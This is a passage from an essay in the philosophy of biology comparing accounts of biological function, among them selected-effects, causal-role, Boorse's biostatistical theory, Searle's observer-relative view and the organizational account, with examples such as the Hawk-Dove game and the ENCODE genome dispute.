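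- A hawk takes the whole prize from a dove, so the hawk gets 4 and the dove 0.
- Two hawks fight. Each has an even chance of gaining 4 or losing 10, so each gets −3 on average.

If a proportion *p* of the population are hawks, the average payoffs are:

Hawk: −3*p* + 4(1 − *p*) = 4 − 7*p*

Dove: 0*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 − 2*p*

These are equal when *p* = 0.4, which is the prize divided by the cost of injury.

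| Proportion of hawks | Hawk's payoff | Dove's payoff | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 4.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 1.8 | 1.95 |
| 40% | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 60% | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

A rare hawk among doves gets twice what they do, so hawks spread. When hawks exceed 40 per cent of the population, they meet each other so often that doves do better, and the proportion of hawks falls. At 40 per cent both types get 1.2, compared with 2 in a population of only doves, so selection has spread a behaviour that leaves the average animal worse off. On the selected-effects account, the function of hawkish behaviour is presumably to win contests, and it can have this function without benefiting the population.

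Christie and colleagues use the Gouldian finch of northern Australia as an example. Red-headed finches have higher levels of testosterone and drive black-headed ones away from nesting holes, but they have less time and energy left for raising young. Wild populations contain about one red-headed bird for every three black-headed ones. By the standard definitions, the function of the raised testosterone is to defeat rivals for nests. That function doesn't explain why a quarter of the birds have raised testosterone, or why red-heads have not replaced black-heads altogether. To explain this, a biologist has to describe how each type's success falls as it becomes more common, which the statement of function omits.

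If biting flies evolved to prefer whichever coat was most common, zebra stripes would deter them only while striped animals were rare. If striped animals became the majority, their stripes would attract flies. The function of the stripes would still be "to deter flies", although the real explanation would be that stripes were unusual.

Considering only Millikan's Normal conditions, in which the trait succeeds, doesn't help either. Some desert plants produce seeds that germinate in different years. This reduces reproduction in good years but keeps some seeds alive through a drought, and we can't understand why the trait spread without counting both kinds of year. Christie and colleagues illustrate this with a simple example. One type of organism has a reproductive output of 1 in good years and 0.5 in bad ones, and its rival has 0.71 in every year. The first has the higher average, 0.75. But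 reproduction multiplies from year to year, so over one good year and one bad year the first type ends up with 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, and its rival with 0.71 × 0.71, or about 0.504. The rival therefore comes out ahead even though it reproduces less in good years.

### What survives of the explanation

Okasha (2022), in *Function in the Light of Frequency-Dependent Selection*, replies that a function was never the whole explanation of a trait. Even for a trait that every member of a species has, a full account would include its genetic basis and the alternatives available. In the finches, defeating rivals is still essential to the explanation. He adds that the selected-effects account is attractive mainly because someone who knew a population's full history could work out what its traits are for. It doesn't matter that nobody could work out the history from the functions.

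According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Garson replies that Christie and colleagues have misunderstood what functions are meant to explain. In the two-thousand-year-old debate about final causes, he argues, it is often necessary to cite a trait's recent or partial contribution to fitness, even if the full story is more complicated. This fits his more modest aim in *Functions and Populations*, where a function only has to help explain why a trait occurs in a population at all.

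Christie and colleagues expected a retreat like this and think it concedes too much. If a function need only be relevant to why a trait exists, rival accounts of function also meet the requirement, since what keeps an organism alive is relevant to why its parts exist. They add that heart sounds would count as a function, because stethoscopes have saved many lives. In *Pressing Christie, Brusse, et al.’s Objection*, Dewey asks a related question about why we should pick out the selected effects and call them functions if many factors are needed to explain how common a trait is.

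Selected-effects theorists have a reasonable answer to the stethoscope example. A selected effect must have given some variants of a trait an advantage over others. Stethoscopes save people whose hearts make ordinary sounds, but there is no reason to think that people with quieter hearts have left fewer descendants because doctors couldn't hear them. Selected-effects theorists can claim that a function explains less while still requiring selection between alternatives. This also partly answers Dewey, because winning contests is something that hawkish behaviour does, while the number of doves is not, even though it matters to a hawk's success.

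Christie and colleagues also describe a case in which the standard definitions might assign no function. Suppose red-headed finches settle a new area and a few black-headed ones arrive later. Red-heads then decline from 100 per cent to their stable level, doing worse than black-heads throughout the decline, so selection never makes them spread. Okasha answers that selection *maintains* them once they reach that level. The Hawk-Dove numbers support his answer. At 40 per cent hawks, an animal that fought other hawks but shared with doves would average 0, while all the others averaged 1.2. A hawk that stopped winning prizes from doves would therefore soon be outcompeted, however hawks first became common.

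Okasha finds a different problem that arises especially for behaviour. In another version of the game, each animal inherits only a tendency to play hawk 40 per cent of the time. An animal that plays hawk today might, by chance, have ancestors that only ever played dove. If a function must be something the animal's own ancestors did, its aggression has no function. Okasha proposes looking at the whole ancestral population instead of the direct line of descent. This also covers the water flea *Daphnia*, whose young grow protective "neck-teeth" when they detect chemicals from predators. The neck-teeth surely have the function of protecting a young *Daphnia* even if none of its ancestors ever met the chemicals.

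Okasha thinks the selected-effects account works where selection leads to a stable balance in which each animal's behaviour is the best response to what the others are doing, but has more trouble where no balance is reached. Male side-blotched lizards in California come in three types. Orange-throated males are aggressive and hold large territories, blue-throated males hold smaller ones, and yellow-throated males look like females and sneak matings on other males' land. As in rock, paper, scissors, yellow beats orange, blue beats yellow and orange beats blue, so the proportions of the three types cycle. Okasha says that at any moment most of the lizards are using a strategy that selection is working against. He doubts that such strategies have functions, though they have them on the selected-effects account. If the account also required a trait to be useful now, a strategy's function would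 come and go with the cycle.

Okasha may be conceding too much here. Orange males persist after many cycles because their aggression gives them an advantage whenever blue males are common enough. This advantage doesn't explain why there are fewer orange males this year, but it helps explain why there are any, which is all Garson requires of a function. The objection does refute the claim that a function by itself explains how common a trait is, since even the Hawk-Dove game is a counterexample.

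The weaker claim may also be enough for signals. Shea (2024) argues that selected effects can still help determine what a signal represents in the more complicated balances that Christie and colleagues describe. In the simplest models, where sender and receiver have the same interests, Okasha shows that accurate signalling is stable once it evolves. But predators and prey have largely opposed interests, and signalling between opponents may never settle into a balance. We can't tell from watching gazelles stot at cheetahs today whether the two species have reached a balance or are partway through a cycle.

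## Functions as contributions to a capacity or goal

A physiologist can explain how a gazelle leaps by finding out what its tendons, muscles and nerves each do and how these activities combine. She does not need to know whether gazelles and cheetahs have reached a balance. In *Functional Analysis*, Cummins (1975) argued that function claims in science are mainly used in explanations of this kind. He thought earlier philosophers had wrongly assumed that a function must explain why a part exists.

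One of Cummins's examples is the contractile vacuole, a small structure that pumps excess water out of single-celled protozoans. Freshwater protozoans would burst without it. Some marine protozoans also have one, although they have the opposite problem. Cummins thinks both kinds have the vacuole because their genetic plan specifies it, whatever it does for them. Selection can help explain why such a plan is common, even if it only filters plans. Cummins's account instead explains such things as how a freshwater protozoan keeps from bursting.

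### Taking a capacity apart

Cummins starts with a capacity of a whole system and breaks it down into simpler capacities of the parts, together with the way the parts are organised. An assembly line can produce a car because each worker can do one fairly simple task and the tasks follow in the right order. A worker may also whistle, but whistling doesn't help to explain how the line produces cars, so it isn't the worker's function there. In full, the function of *x* in a system *s* is to φ, relative to an analysis *A* of *s*'s capacity to ψ, if and only if:

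1. *x* is capable of φ-ing in *s*.
2. *A* appropriately and adequately explains *s*'s capacity to ψ, partly by citing *x*'s capacity to φ in *s*.

For the heart, φ is pumping, *s* is the circulatory system and ψ is carrying food, oxygen and wastes around the body. Cummins also considers the circulatory system's capacity to make noise at different tempos. Each part of the system makes its own sound, these sounds combine into a general noise, and the noise can speed up and slow down because the heart can beat at different rates. Relative to this capacity, the heart's function seems to be to make a throbbing sound.

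He tries to avoid this result by asking when an analysis is appropriate. An analysis explains more when the parts' capacities are much simpler than the whole system's capacity and different in kind, and when the parts are organised in a complex way. Explaining circulation by pumping does well on all three criteria. Explaining a noise by smaller noises does badly, so talk of functions has little point there. He admits that this is a matter of degree. He also allows that "the heart functions as a noise-maker" would sound perfectly natural in an explanation of some psychological capacity. For example, if the sound of a mother's heart helps her baby to settle, making that sound is one of the heart's functions relative to the baby's capacity to settle.

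Tumours easily meet the test of complexity. Many can't grow beyond a small size without a blood supply, and their cells release signals that make nearby blood vessels sprout towards them. The function of these signals, relative to the tumour's capacity to grow, is to bring in blood. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some commentators see the causal-role account's application to disease and death as a virtue, while others think it takes the account too far from standard biological practice. A researcher looking for a drug that starves tumours would probably take the first view, but she doesn't think the signals ought to work, and the patient is better off when they fail.

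The investigator therefore seems to choose which capacity to explain, much as she fills in the goal state in Weber's formula. One researcher may analyse the patient's capacity to stay alive and another the tumour's capacity to grow, and Cummins's definition doesn't rank either above the other. *A Modal Theory of Function* gives the example of a project that sets out to explain why the eye is moist. In that project the eyelid's function is to keep the eye moist, but a different project could give the eyelid a different function. The investigator's choice doesn't determine whether the eyelid moistens the eye or whether the tumour's signals attract blood vessels.

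### Survival and reproduction as the goal

Cummins objected to a version of the obvious remedy, which is to restrict functions to contributions to survival and reproduction. He argued that we would still say pigeons' wings have the function of enabling flight even if flying became a waste of energy and no longer helped pigeons maintain their species. The restriction also needs a justification. If survival matters because surviving is the organism's own function, then that function needs explaining too, and a regress begins. If biologists are just interested in survival, we still don't know why they call contributions to it functions.

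Boorse (1977), in *Health as a Theoretical Concept*, avoids the regress by appealing to goals. Organisms are goal-directed, and their goals form a hierarchy. Cells make compounds that let muscles contract, the muscles let a spider spin a web, and the web helps the spider survive and reproduce. A part's function is its contribution to the goals at the top of this hierarchy.

The hierarchy doesn't fully determine those top goals, because most behaviour serves the individual, its genes and its species at once. Boorse concedes that "a biologist's interests" must decide between these goals, and that geneticists and ecologists may choose differently. He settles on individual survival and reproduction because physiology textbooks seem to use them. He still regards function claims as value-free, since whether a part contributes to a chosen goal is a matter of fact.

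Christopher Boorse defines a part's normal function as "a statistically typical contribution by it to their individual survival and reproduction", where "their" refers to the members of a reference class. A reference class is a natural class of organisms with a uniform functional design, which in practice he takes to be "an age group of a sex of a species". A part functions abnormally when its efficiency falls more than a certain distance below the class average, and he accepts that this distance is a matter of convention.

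The word "typical" excludes accidents such as the headache that saved a man from a bomb. It also explains why doctors treat a failure to make insulin as a disease but not a failure to make vitamin C, since human bodies typically make insulin but not vitamin C.

Air pollution is a hard case for this definition. If dirty air irritates everybody's lungs, then irritated lungs are typical and count as normal, though doctors would call them diseased. Boorse responds by adding that a limitation on functional ability is also a disease if environmental agents cause it. This correctly classifies the lungs as diseased, but the average is no longer the whole standard. We now have to compare people's lungs with what they would be like in clean air, which we can't learn from the average for a population that has only ever breathed dirty air.

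### Which organisms to compare

*What is it to be healthy?* (Kingma 2007) raises a more general problem about which group the average is taken from. Suppose fifty-year-old men score 100 on average in a test of liver function, and a liver counts as diseased if it scores below 70 per cent of the average. A heavy drinker of that age who scores 55 then has a diseased liver. But if heavy drinkers of his age form a separate reference class with an average of 60, the threshold falls to 42 and the same liver, unchanged, counts as healthy.

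Boorse would refuse to give heavy drinkers their own reference class. He can't justify this by saying that their livers are diseased, because the reference class is supposed to determine which livers are diseased. Kingma examines his phrase about natural classes of uniform design and finds no other justification in it. A class can't qualify by being common, since short-sighted people are common and queen bees, who surely deserve their own class, are rare. Uniformity doesn't help either, because people with the same genetic syndrome can be strikingly alike. Reading "design" as whatever natural selection maintains would include sickle-cell anaemia, and Boorse denies that evolution is relevant to physiological function.

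She then imagines a rival theory that is the same as Boorse's except that it also divides people by sexual orientation. Boorse's theory classifies homosexuality as a disease because it interferes with statistically typical reproductive function, although he denies that this makes it bad or means that anyone ought to treat it. The rival theory classifies homosexuality as normal. Both theories can use the same statistics, so we can't use the statistics to choose between them.

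Kingma expects Boorse to reply that his reference classes are the ones the concept of health involves. Someone may choose wood over concrete for a house because of her values, but that doesn't make wood an evaluative concept. Kingma accepts the comparison but thinks it leaves Boorse with the weaker claim that his account is free of values once someone has fixed the reference classes.

Jakub Wiśniewski has proposed a way to fix reference classes without values. A natural class would count as one only if its shared features don't reduce its members' prospects of survival and reproduction below the average for the species. This would exclude heavy drinkers without first calling them ill. Kingma (2012), in *A note on being healthy*, replies that women can expect to live longer than men in nearly all human societies, which suggests that men might fail to qualify as a reference class.

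Her argument shows that statistics don't determine which class to use, but it doesn't follow that values must. *A Naturalist Response to Kingma's Critique of Naturalist Accounts* argues, against her, that naturalists can defend their choice of classes and goals. One possible defence is a theory of development that explains why sex and age, unlike heavy drinking, come with sets of matching organs. Such a theory would need more than statistics, and it couldn't assume that drinking damages the liver, because "damage" already presupposes a standard.

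### Dispositions and organisms' goals

In *Functions*, Bigelow and Pargetter (1987) replace typical contributions with dispositions, or propensities. They count an effect of a trait as a function if it "confers a survival enhancing propensity on a creature that possesses it". Blood can have the function of clotting in someone who never bleeds, just as a glass can be fragile without ever breaking. On this account, the mutant bacterium's new enzyme also has a function from the start.

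Salmon are a harder case. Cummins observed that in some species the working of the sex organs leads to the animal's death. If "survival" means the survival of the individual, these organs don't improve the fish's chances and so have no function, which can't be right. A defender could replace survival with fitness. That seems sensible, but it changes the goal state, and we can't derive the new goal from the dispositions themselves.

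Boorse's definition includes reproduction and so covers the salmon, but it doesn't explain how to combine the goals of survival and reproduction when they conflict. *Survival, Reproduction, and Functional Efficiency* (2022) illustrates the difficulty with hereditary breast and ovarian cancer syndrome. If we combine the goals by measuring biological fitness, the syndrome doesn't count as a disorder. Without fitness, it is unclear how to measure the syndrome's combined effect on both goals without bringing in values.

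Mitchell, in *Function, Fitness and Disposition*, objects that Bigelow and Pargetter don't address the problem that led philosophers to look at history. A trait's present disposition to help an animal survive doesn't explain how the animal came to have the trait. This omission is serious if functions are supposed to explain origins, but Cummins denies that they are.

Corey Maley and Gualtiero Piccinini proposed another goal-based account in 2017. As Dong and Piccinini restate it, functions are "regular contributions to organisms' goals by a type of trait". The goals are survival, development, reproduction and helping others, which populations of organisms must pursue to continue existing. Neurons, for example, transmit signals and give off heat, but only transmitting signals is a function, because only the signals regularly contribute to one of these goals. The contribution must also come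 at an appropriate rate in an appropriate situation, so it is not a malfunction when digestion slows during hard exercise because the muscles need the blood.

Helping is the most doubtful goal on the list, because it includes helping members of other species. Liver flukes are parasitic worms that infect people and other animals. An infected liver regularly supplies them with food and shelter, but nobody thinks this is one of the liver's functions. Maley and Piccinini could exclude the flukes by replying that a population of people doesn't need to support them to continue existing, but this might also exclude many kinds of help the list is meant to include, since a population can often survive without helping other species. They need a way to tell whether an animal that benefits another is pursuing a goal or being exploited.

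### How much human DNA has a function?

A dispute about the human genome shows how much can depend on these choices. In 2012 the ENCODE project, a consortium that set out to catalogue the functional elements in human DNA, published *An integrated encyclopedia of DNA elements in the human genome*. It reported that 80.4 per cent of the genome takes part in at least one biochemical event in at least one cell type. The consortium counted a stretch of DNA as functional if it encodes a defined product, such as a protein, or shows a reproducible biochemical signature, such as protein binding.

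In *On the Immortality of Television Sets* (2013), Dan Graur and his colleagues attacked the claim, defended the selected-effects account and put the share of the genome that selection preserves at less than 10 per cent. Biologists estimate this share by comparing the DNA of different species. Harmless mutations accumulate freely, but selection removes many harmful ones, so a sequence that has changed unusually little has probably been doing something useful. Chris Rands and colleagues used such a comparison in 2014 and estimated the share at 8.2 per cent.

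Graur and his colleagues also pointed out that if 80 per cent of the genome is functional and selection protects less than 10 per cent, then at least 70 per cent has functions that no mutation can harm. This is absurd if having a function means mattering to the organism, but not if it means only that something reproducible happens at that stretch of DNA. A protein may bind to a stretch of DNA in every liver cell without making any difference to the liver. If a mutation stops the binding, the stretch loses its function by ENCODE's criterion, but the organism is no worse off.

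Most of the difference between the 80 and 10 per cent figures comes from using different standards of function, and both measurements could be accurate. Some disagreement about facts remains, because a comparison between species can miss DNA that became useful only recently, or DNA whose length matters but whose exact sequence doesn't. Biologists can look for such cases by deleting a stretch of DNA and checking whether this harms the cell or animal. In 2014, members of the ENCODE project distinguished biochemical, evolutionary and genetic evidence of function, and discussed the limits of each.

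ENCODE's criterion for function is weaker than Cummins's, so the dispute with its critics is not simply one between Cummins's notion of function and Millikan's. ENCODE's criterion requires only a reproducible event, whereas Cummins also requires someone to specify a capacity of the cell or the body and show that the event helps to explain it. Cheng cites a paper on the dispute by Pierre-Luc Germain, Emanuele Ratti and Federico Boem, who read the 80 per cent as DNA that is very likely to play a causal role in phenomena that matter to biomedical research. Their reading supplies the missing capacities and makes the claim more reasonable, but the relevant capacities are now the ones that medical researchers care about.

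### Different sciences, different functions

Pluralists hold that biology needs more than one notion of function. Cheng quotes Godfrey-Smith's advice to "accept both senses of function, and keep them strictly distinct", meaning Cummins's sense and the historical one. Millikan (2021) agrees that both are legitimate and complains that other philosophers keep presenting her as Cummins's opponent. She also argues that the two notions can apply to the same thing. The heart's pumping, for example, helped hearts spread in the past and explains circulation now.

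Philip Kitcher and Paul Griffiths have tried to unify the two notions by treating the fitness of the whole organism as what functions help to explain. Their account works for hearts but excludes the tumour's signals, so a cancer researcher would still need another word for what the signals contribute.

Boorse accepts that pluralism solves the problem of new mutations and fossils that have no known history of selection, since a pluralist can apply the causal-role account to them. But he argues that each account is also too broad, and that combining them doesn't make either narrower. As Cheng reports, the historical account seems to imply that selfish DNA has functions, and the causal-role account seems to imply that mist has the function of producing rainbows.

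Cheng replies that Cummins was introducing a useful concept for sciences such as anatomy and physiology, not analysing the everyday word. He suggests reading "the function" in Cummins's sense as "one salient effect". On that reading, it isn't odd to say that mist produces rainbows as a salient effect, or that some cancer-causing genes kill people as one. But the paraphrase also removes the standard of evaluation. Even if a thumping noise is a salient effect of the heart, a quiet heart hasn't failed at anything. An effect also has to be salient to someone.

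## The case that the standard comes from the observer

If an effect counts as the heart's function only because someone finds it salient, the standard for a good heart may come from the people who study hearts. Immanuel Kant defended an early version of this idea in 1790. He held that humans can't help understanding living things as if they had purposes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that the purposes we see in nature are only apparent, and that we see them because our cognitive faculties are limited.

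Kant did think that something about organisms prompts this judgement. He believed that nobody could explain them in purely mechanical terms. On Hannah Ginsborg's reading, he thought the same of complicated artefacts, but organisms differ from artefacts because they regenerate and reproduce. A tree grows new leaves and produces other trees, while a watch with a missing wheel stays broken. We therefore credit the tree with a natural purposiveness that the watch lacks.

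So Kant's view allows for real differences between trees and watches. It doesn't imply that anyone designed the tree or that the tree wants anything. It resembles what Daniel Dennett later called the intentional stance, in which we predict what something will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. Kant's view doesn't make purposes a matter of taste, because the judgement comes from the way human minds work, and a biologist can't escape it by taking an interest in something else.

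### From values to functions

In *The Construction of Social Reality*, Searle (1995) argues that functions depend on what people value, and that people could have valued different things. He starts by distinguishing intrinsic features from observer-relative ones. An object's mass is intrinsic because it doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. Being a screwdriver is observer-relative because an object is a screwdriver only if people made it as one, use it as one or regard it as one. It is still a fact that the object is a screwdriver, and someone who denies it is wrong.

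He puts all functions in the observer-relative class, including those of organs. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The heart pumps blood, and this helps to keep the animal alive. These are causal facts, and there are no other natural facts in the case.
2. To say that pumping is the heart's *function* is to add something, because we can now speak of malfunction, heart disease, and better and worse hearts.
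3. What we add is a set of values, chiefly the value of survival and reproduction.
4. Values depend on minds.
5. Functions therefore depend on minds too.

Searle supports the second premise by pointing out that we don't call one stone better than another until we have given stones a use, such as holding down papers. He supports the third by imagining that our values change. If people prized thumping above everything, the noisier heart would be the better one. If they prized death and extinction, they would say that a function of cancer is to speed death. These judgments would change without anyone learning anything new about hearts or tumours.

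He still allows that biologists discover functions. When Harvey discovered what the heart does, he also discovered its function, because people already valued survival. Hearts also keep working when nobody pays attention to them, whereas a coin functions as money only while people continue to treat it as money.

Searle then poses a dilemma for anyone who wants to define functions without values. If the definition refers only to causes, functions are merely causes and nothing about them explains success or failure. If it refers to survival or health because we value them, functions are observer-relative. Wright and Millikan define functions by causes, and Searle objects that their definitions would give colds the function of spreading cold germs, since colds do spread germs and would not exist otherwise. He adds that his heart would still have the function of pumping even if Darwin's account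 of how hearts evolved were false.

A selected-effects theorist can answer both objections. Spreading germs is a function of the virus's traits, not of anything in the patient, just as the sleeping-sickness parasite's changing coat has a function for the parasite. And Millikan is offering a theoretical definition, which Searle accepts as long as nobody mistakes it for the ordinary notion of function.

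His complaint about normativity is harder to answer. Past selection explains why the woman with the weak heart has a heart at all, but it is less clear why it should also set a standard for that heart. Authors, printers and readers all agree to treat a manuscript as the standard for a printed page, but nobody has made such an agreement about ancestral hearts.

Searle also offers a weaker piece of evidence. The function of oars is to row, and to row is to push against water with a lever that turns on a fixed point. Yet it sounds wrong to say that the function of oars is to push against water in this way. Statements about beliefs are just as sensitive to wording, so he takes this as a clue that functions involve minds. But statements using "because" can be just as sensitive. If the heaviest lorry in the county is also the reddest, a bridge may have collapsed because the heaviest lorry crossed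 it, but not because the reddest one did. The collapse still doesn't depend on an observer, so sensitivity to wording doesn't show that functions do.

### True and worth knowing

Weber finds two claims in this argument and thinks both are mistaken. One is that functions exist only relative to values. The other is that talk of functions adds nothing natural to talk of causes, so science could do without it. The claims are separate, because even if functions were nothing but causes, they would be as real as causes.

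Against the first claim he uses his four-place formula, which makes a function claim true when the system's having the goal state depends on the part's activity. For the heart and its pumping, he fills in the formula in three ways:

| Goal state | System | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Circulation of the blood | The cardiovascular system | The system's capacity to carry oxygen and nutrients depends on the heart's pumping |
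| Fitness | The whole mammal | The mammal's capacity to survive and reproduce depends on the heart's pumping |
| The fitness that led selection to favour hearts | The mammal and its ancestors | The ancestors' fitness depended on pumping, selection favoured hearts for it, and mammals have hearts today as a result |

The first row corresponds to Cummins's account, the second roughly to Bigelow and Pargetter's, and the third to Millikan's and Neander's. Weber concludes that these accounts share one core meaning of "function" and differ only in the goal state, and sometimes in the system. The accidental double with no ancestors shows how this works. Its circulation and its capacity to survive depend on its heart's pumping, so the claims in the first two rows are true of it, while the claim in the third row is false. Defenders of the different accounts can agree on all of this. (He admits that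 his formula doesn't fit every account, and in particular not those that find a single built-in organization in each organism.)

None of the three claims mentions an observer. They would depend on observers only if the dependence between part and goal state did, so Weber examines that dependence. Heart contractions cause blood to flow, but he finds it odd to say that pumping *causes* the circulatory system's capacity to carry oxygen, because the pumping, the vessels and the blood together make up that capacity. For fitness he suggests "grounding", a relation in which one fact holds in virtue of another without being its effect. He doesn't insist that one relation fits every case. Some philosophers doubt that grounding or even causation is independent of minds, but Searle takes causation to be independent, so he can't use that general doubt to argue that functions in particular depend on observers.

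Weber argues that, on this analysis, Searle has confused being relative to a goal state with being relative to a mind. A train can travel at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track and be at rest relative to its passengers, and both would be true even if nobody measured either speed. A person's interests determine which speed she asks about. Similarly, biologists may study what hearts contribute to survival because we value survival. Their findings would still be true if nobody valued it, though they might not be worth knowing.

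This helps to explain why biologists sometimes agree on all the other facts about a structure but disagree about whether it has a function. Weber thinks they may be assuming different goal states. He cites Germain, Ratti and Boem's paper on the ENCODE dispute, in which one biologist may have the workings of the cell in mind and another the fitness of the organism.

The same distinction lets Weber accept that his formula allows indefinitely many functions. Following Philip Kitcher, he says that only a tiny fraction of the truths in any subject, including functions, are scientifically significant.

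He answers the second claim by comparing "function" with "cause". Saying that Billy caused a window to shatter adds nothing to saying that he shattered it, but the word "cause" is still useful because it lets us generalise about shattering, pushing and scraping. "Function" likewise lets biologists generalise about hearts, ion channels and the dances of honeybees, even though the kind of dependence may differ between them. This is a good reason for biologists to keep the word, but it doesn't explain why we call some hearts better than others, the question that led Searle to bring in values.

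### Which goal state sets the standard

Searle could accept every row of the table, since he never denied that survival depends on pumping. On his view, we apply our values when we choose one completed claim and use it to judge whether a heart is good.

Suppose one of the woman's heart valves begins to leak, making her heart noisier. On Weber's analysis, it is true both that her heart has got worse relative to circulation and that it has improved relative to making an audible sound. A doctor can't use the formula to decide which of these describes the heart's condition. The comparison with trains has the same consequence. A train has many speeds, none of which is its proper speed, so if functions are like speeds, the heart has many functions and no proper one.

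Weber tentatively suggests that a goal state must have some stability. This might exclude a passing flutter, but it won't exclude death, which is a very stable state.

He would probably not regard any of this as a failure, because the only normativity he recognises is that a part may fail to do what it has a disposition to do. He says he lacks the space to defend this view properly. By that test, though, a heart that stops thumping has failed just as much as one that stops pumping. We still need a reason to call only the second heart diseased, and an obvious one is that the woman and her doctor want her to live. So Weber may be right about what makes each function claim true, while Searle is right about why we treat one of them as the standard.

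But Searle hasn't shown that the values have to be ours. He sometimes writes of values "that we hold", and sometimes of our accepting that survival has a value "for organisms". Survival can have value for an organism without our valuing it. Almost nobody wants the sleeping-sickness parasite to survive, yet biologists assign its coat proteins the function of hiding it. Searle also says that money could have the hidden function of maintaining a society's power relations, provided that this serves some purpose, even one the speaker doesn't share. If a function can rest on a value that the speaker rejects, the function of the coat proteins may rest on what is good for the parasite rather than on what the biologist wants.

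### Goods that belong to the organism

The philosopher Mark Bedau argues that purposes do involve value, but that the value needn't be the observer's. *Goal-directed systems and the good* begins with a marble in a bowl. Whichever way someone pushes the marble, it rolls back to the bottom, so by some definitions it is pursuing a goal, though nobody believes it is. Bedau complicates another such system, a pendulum, with additions such as a magnet, a balloon and a rubber band, and finds that the result still has no goal.

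He then imagines a creature that uses a marble in a bowl as its organ of balance. The marble rolls as before, but its rolling now helps the creature stay upright, and so it has a function. Bedau concludes that the plain marble had no function because its rolling benefited nothing. The creature is also more complicated than a bowl, but he doesn't think this explains the difference, since a solar system can be very complicated without having any goals. He had earlier argued similarly against defining functions by selection, imagining a lifeless world in which crystals undergo natural selection but nothing has a function.

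By "X is good for Y" he means roughly three things:

- Y has interests of its own.
- Those interests don't depend on any value that a third party places on Y.
- X promotes those interests or is part of them.

Water is good for a plant in this sense, although the plant doesn't want it. Running water keeps a whirlpool going over a bath plughole, but it isn't good for the whirlpool, because a whirlpool can't be better or worse off.

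Bedau objects to making goals depend on human interest because there are probably forms of life that nobody will ever discover, and these have goals too. Searle could reply that we apply our values to organisms we never meet, much as we might suppose that there are beautiful valleys on distant planets. Bedau also says that caring whether a marble returns to the bottom of a bowl doesn't give the marble a goal. This objection is more persuasive, since someone can watch the marble anxiously without changing what it is doing.

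If a function must provide a benefit, spoiling rival sperm would not be a function of the fruit fly gene that does it, even though selection favoured it, because a gene, unlike a fly, presumably can't be better or worse off. But a benefit can't be enough, or the headache that saved a man from a bomb would have had a function. Bedau claims only that value is part of what makes a system goal-directed.

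The larger difficulty is whether goodness itself depends on observers. Bedau quotes the philosopher J. Baird Callicott, who thinks that observers project value onto nature and that no value would remain if all consciousness disappeared. Anyone who accepts both Callicott's view of value and Bedau's link between value and purpose holds a position close to Searle's. Bedau acknowledges that his theory permits this, but replies that people mostly argue about whether *ethical* values are facts, whereas we can investigate whether water makes a plant healthier.

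A botanist can find this out once she knows what counts as health in a plant. But if a healthy plant is one whose parts do what they are supposed to do, we have explained function and goodness in terms of each other. Bedau says that this circle is a problem only for those who explain goodness in terms of function, and that two such ideas can still be informative together. That may be true, but if each explains the other, neither can be the source of the standard.

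### Whether persistence is the only good

Peter McLaughlin's 2001 book *What Functions Explain* offers a more definite account of what is good for a living thing. As Holt (2020), in *Functional Relations Between Biological Systems*, sets it out, to say that the function of X for a system S is Y is to say at least that:

1. X does Y, or makes it possible.
2. Y is good for S.
3. By being good for S, Y helps to produce or maintain X.

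The woman's heart pumps blood, the pumping is good for her, and her living body keeps maintaining the heart. The Earth's path round the sun is good for plants, but the Earth would follow it anyway, so the third condition fails. The second condition excludes systems that maintain themselves without benefiting. In one of Bedau's examples, which Holt quotes, a floating stick stays trapped against a rock partly because of the backwash it creates, but this benefits nothing.

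McLaughlin also has to explain why anything can be good for an organism. Pumping is good for circulation, and circulation is good for the supply of oxygen, but we can always ask what that is good for. He ends the series with systems that stay in existence by rebuilding themselves, as organisms do when they replace their own parts. An efficient detonator helps a torpedo do what torpedoes characteristically do, but this destroys the torpedo. By contrast, McLaughlin argues, an organism's characteristic activity is rebuilding itself, so whatever helps it do this also preserves it. He concludes that whatever is good for this activity is good for the organism.

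Holt thinks this conclusion depends on a hidden value judgement. McLaughlin has shown that pumping is good for keeping the woman alive, but to conclude that it is good for *her*, he has to assume that staying alive is good for her. Most of us would agree, but he claims to be describing how organisms work, and Holt argues that nothing in their organization justifies the assumption. She thinks it comes from the beliefs of the biologists who assign the functions, which would mean that McLaughlin has relied on the observer's values.

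The assumption also has awkward results. A flame draws in oxygen and constantly replaces the matter it consists of. Holt sees no reason why self-renewal would make continued existence good for an organism but not for a flame or a hurricane. McLaughlin can't exclude these cases by saying that nothing is good for a flame, because self-renewal was his reason for saying that things are good for organisms.

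Other results are too narrow. Some cells help destroy themselves, and some traits help other organisms but harm the one that has them. Holt doubts that an account that treats persistence as the only good can explain such traits. The salmon whose sex organs cause its death raises the same problem. McLaughlin could add reproduction to his list of goods, but he would then need a reason that doesn't come from self-renewal, because the salmon's offspring are separate organisms.

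These objections show that McLaughlin needs a premise he hasn't defended, but not that the premise is true only relative to observers. That would require that people with different values could correctly judge different things to be good for the organism, which is hard to believe even about a plant. A community that prized withered plants would welcome a drought, but the drought wouldn't be good for the plants. Likewise, if we all came to prize thumping, we might start to call it the heart's function, but someone whose heart thumped without pumping would still be dying. An opponent of Searle can use such cases to argue that what is good for an organism doesn't depend on what we value. She would still have to explain why the same reasoning doesn't apply to a flame, which also goes out without oxygen whatever anyone wants.

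## The case that the standard comes from the organism

A candle flame sustains itself by keeping the temperature high enough for burning, turning wax into vapour, and drawing in fresh air while carrying waste gases away. If it stopped doing these things, it would go out. Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, accept that a flame therefore has to behave in a certain way, and that even a flame has norms of a kind. But they deny that its parts have functions, because on their account only a system whose distinct parts maintain one another, as an organism's do, has parts with functions.

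On the organizational account, a part's function is its contribution to a self-maintaining system that in turn maintains the part. McLaughlin's theory belongs to the same family and requires that the effect be good for the system. Mossio and his co-authors leave out this condition and try to derive the standard from how the system is organized.

### Processes and constraints

The account starts by distinguishing processes from constraints. Processes are the changes that go on in a living thing, such as chemical reactions and the flow of blood. A constraint affects a process without being altered by it. An enzyme, for example, speeds up a reaction that turns one substance into another, and is still there afterwards to do the same again. On a larger scale, the walls of an artery direct the flow of blood and are still there after the blood has passed.

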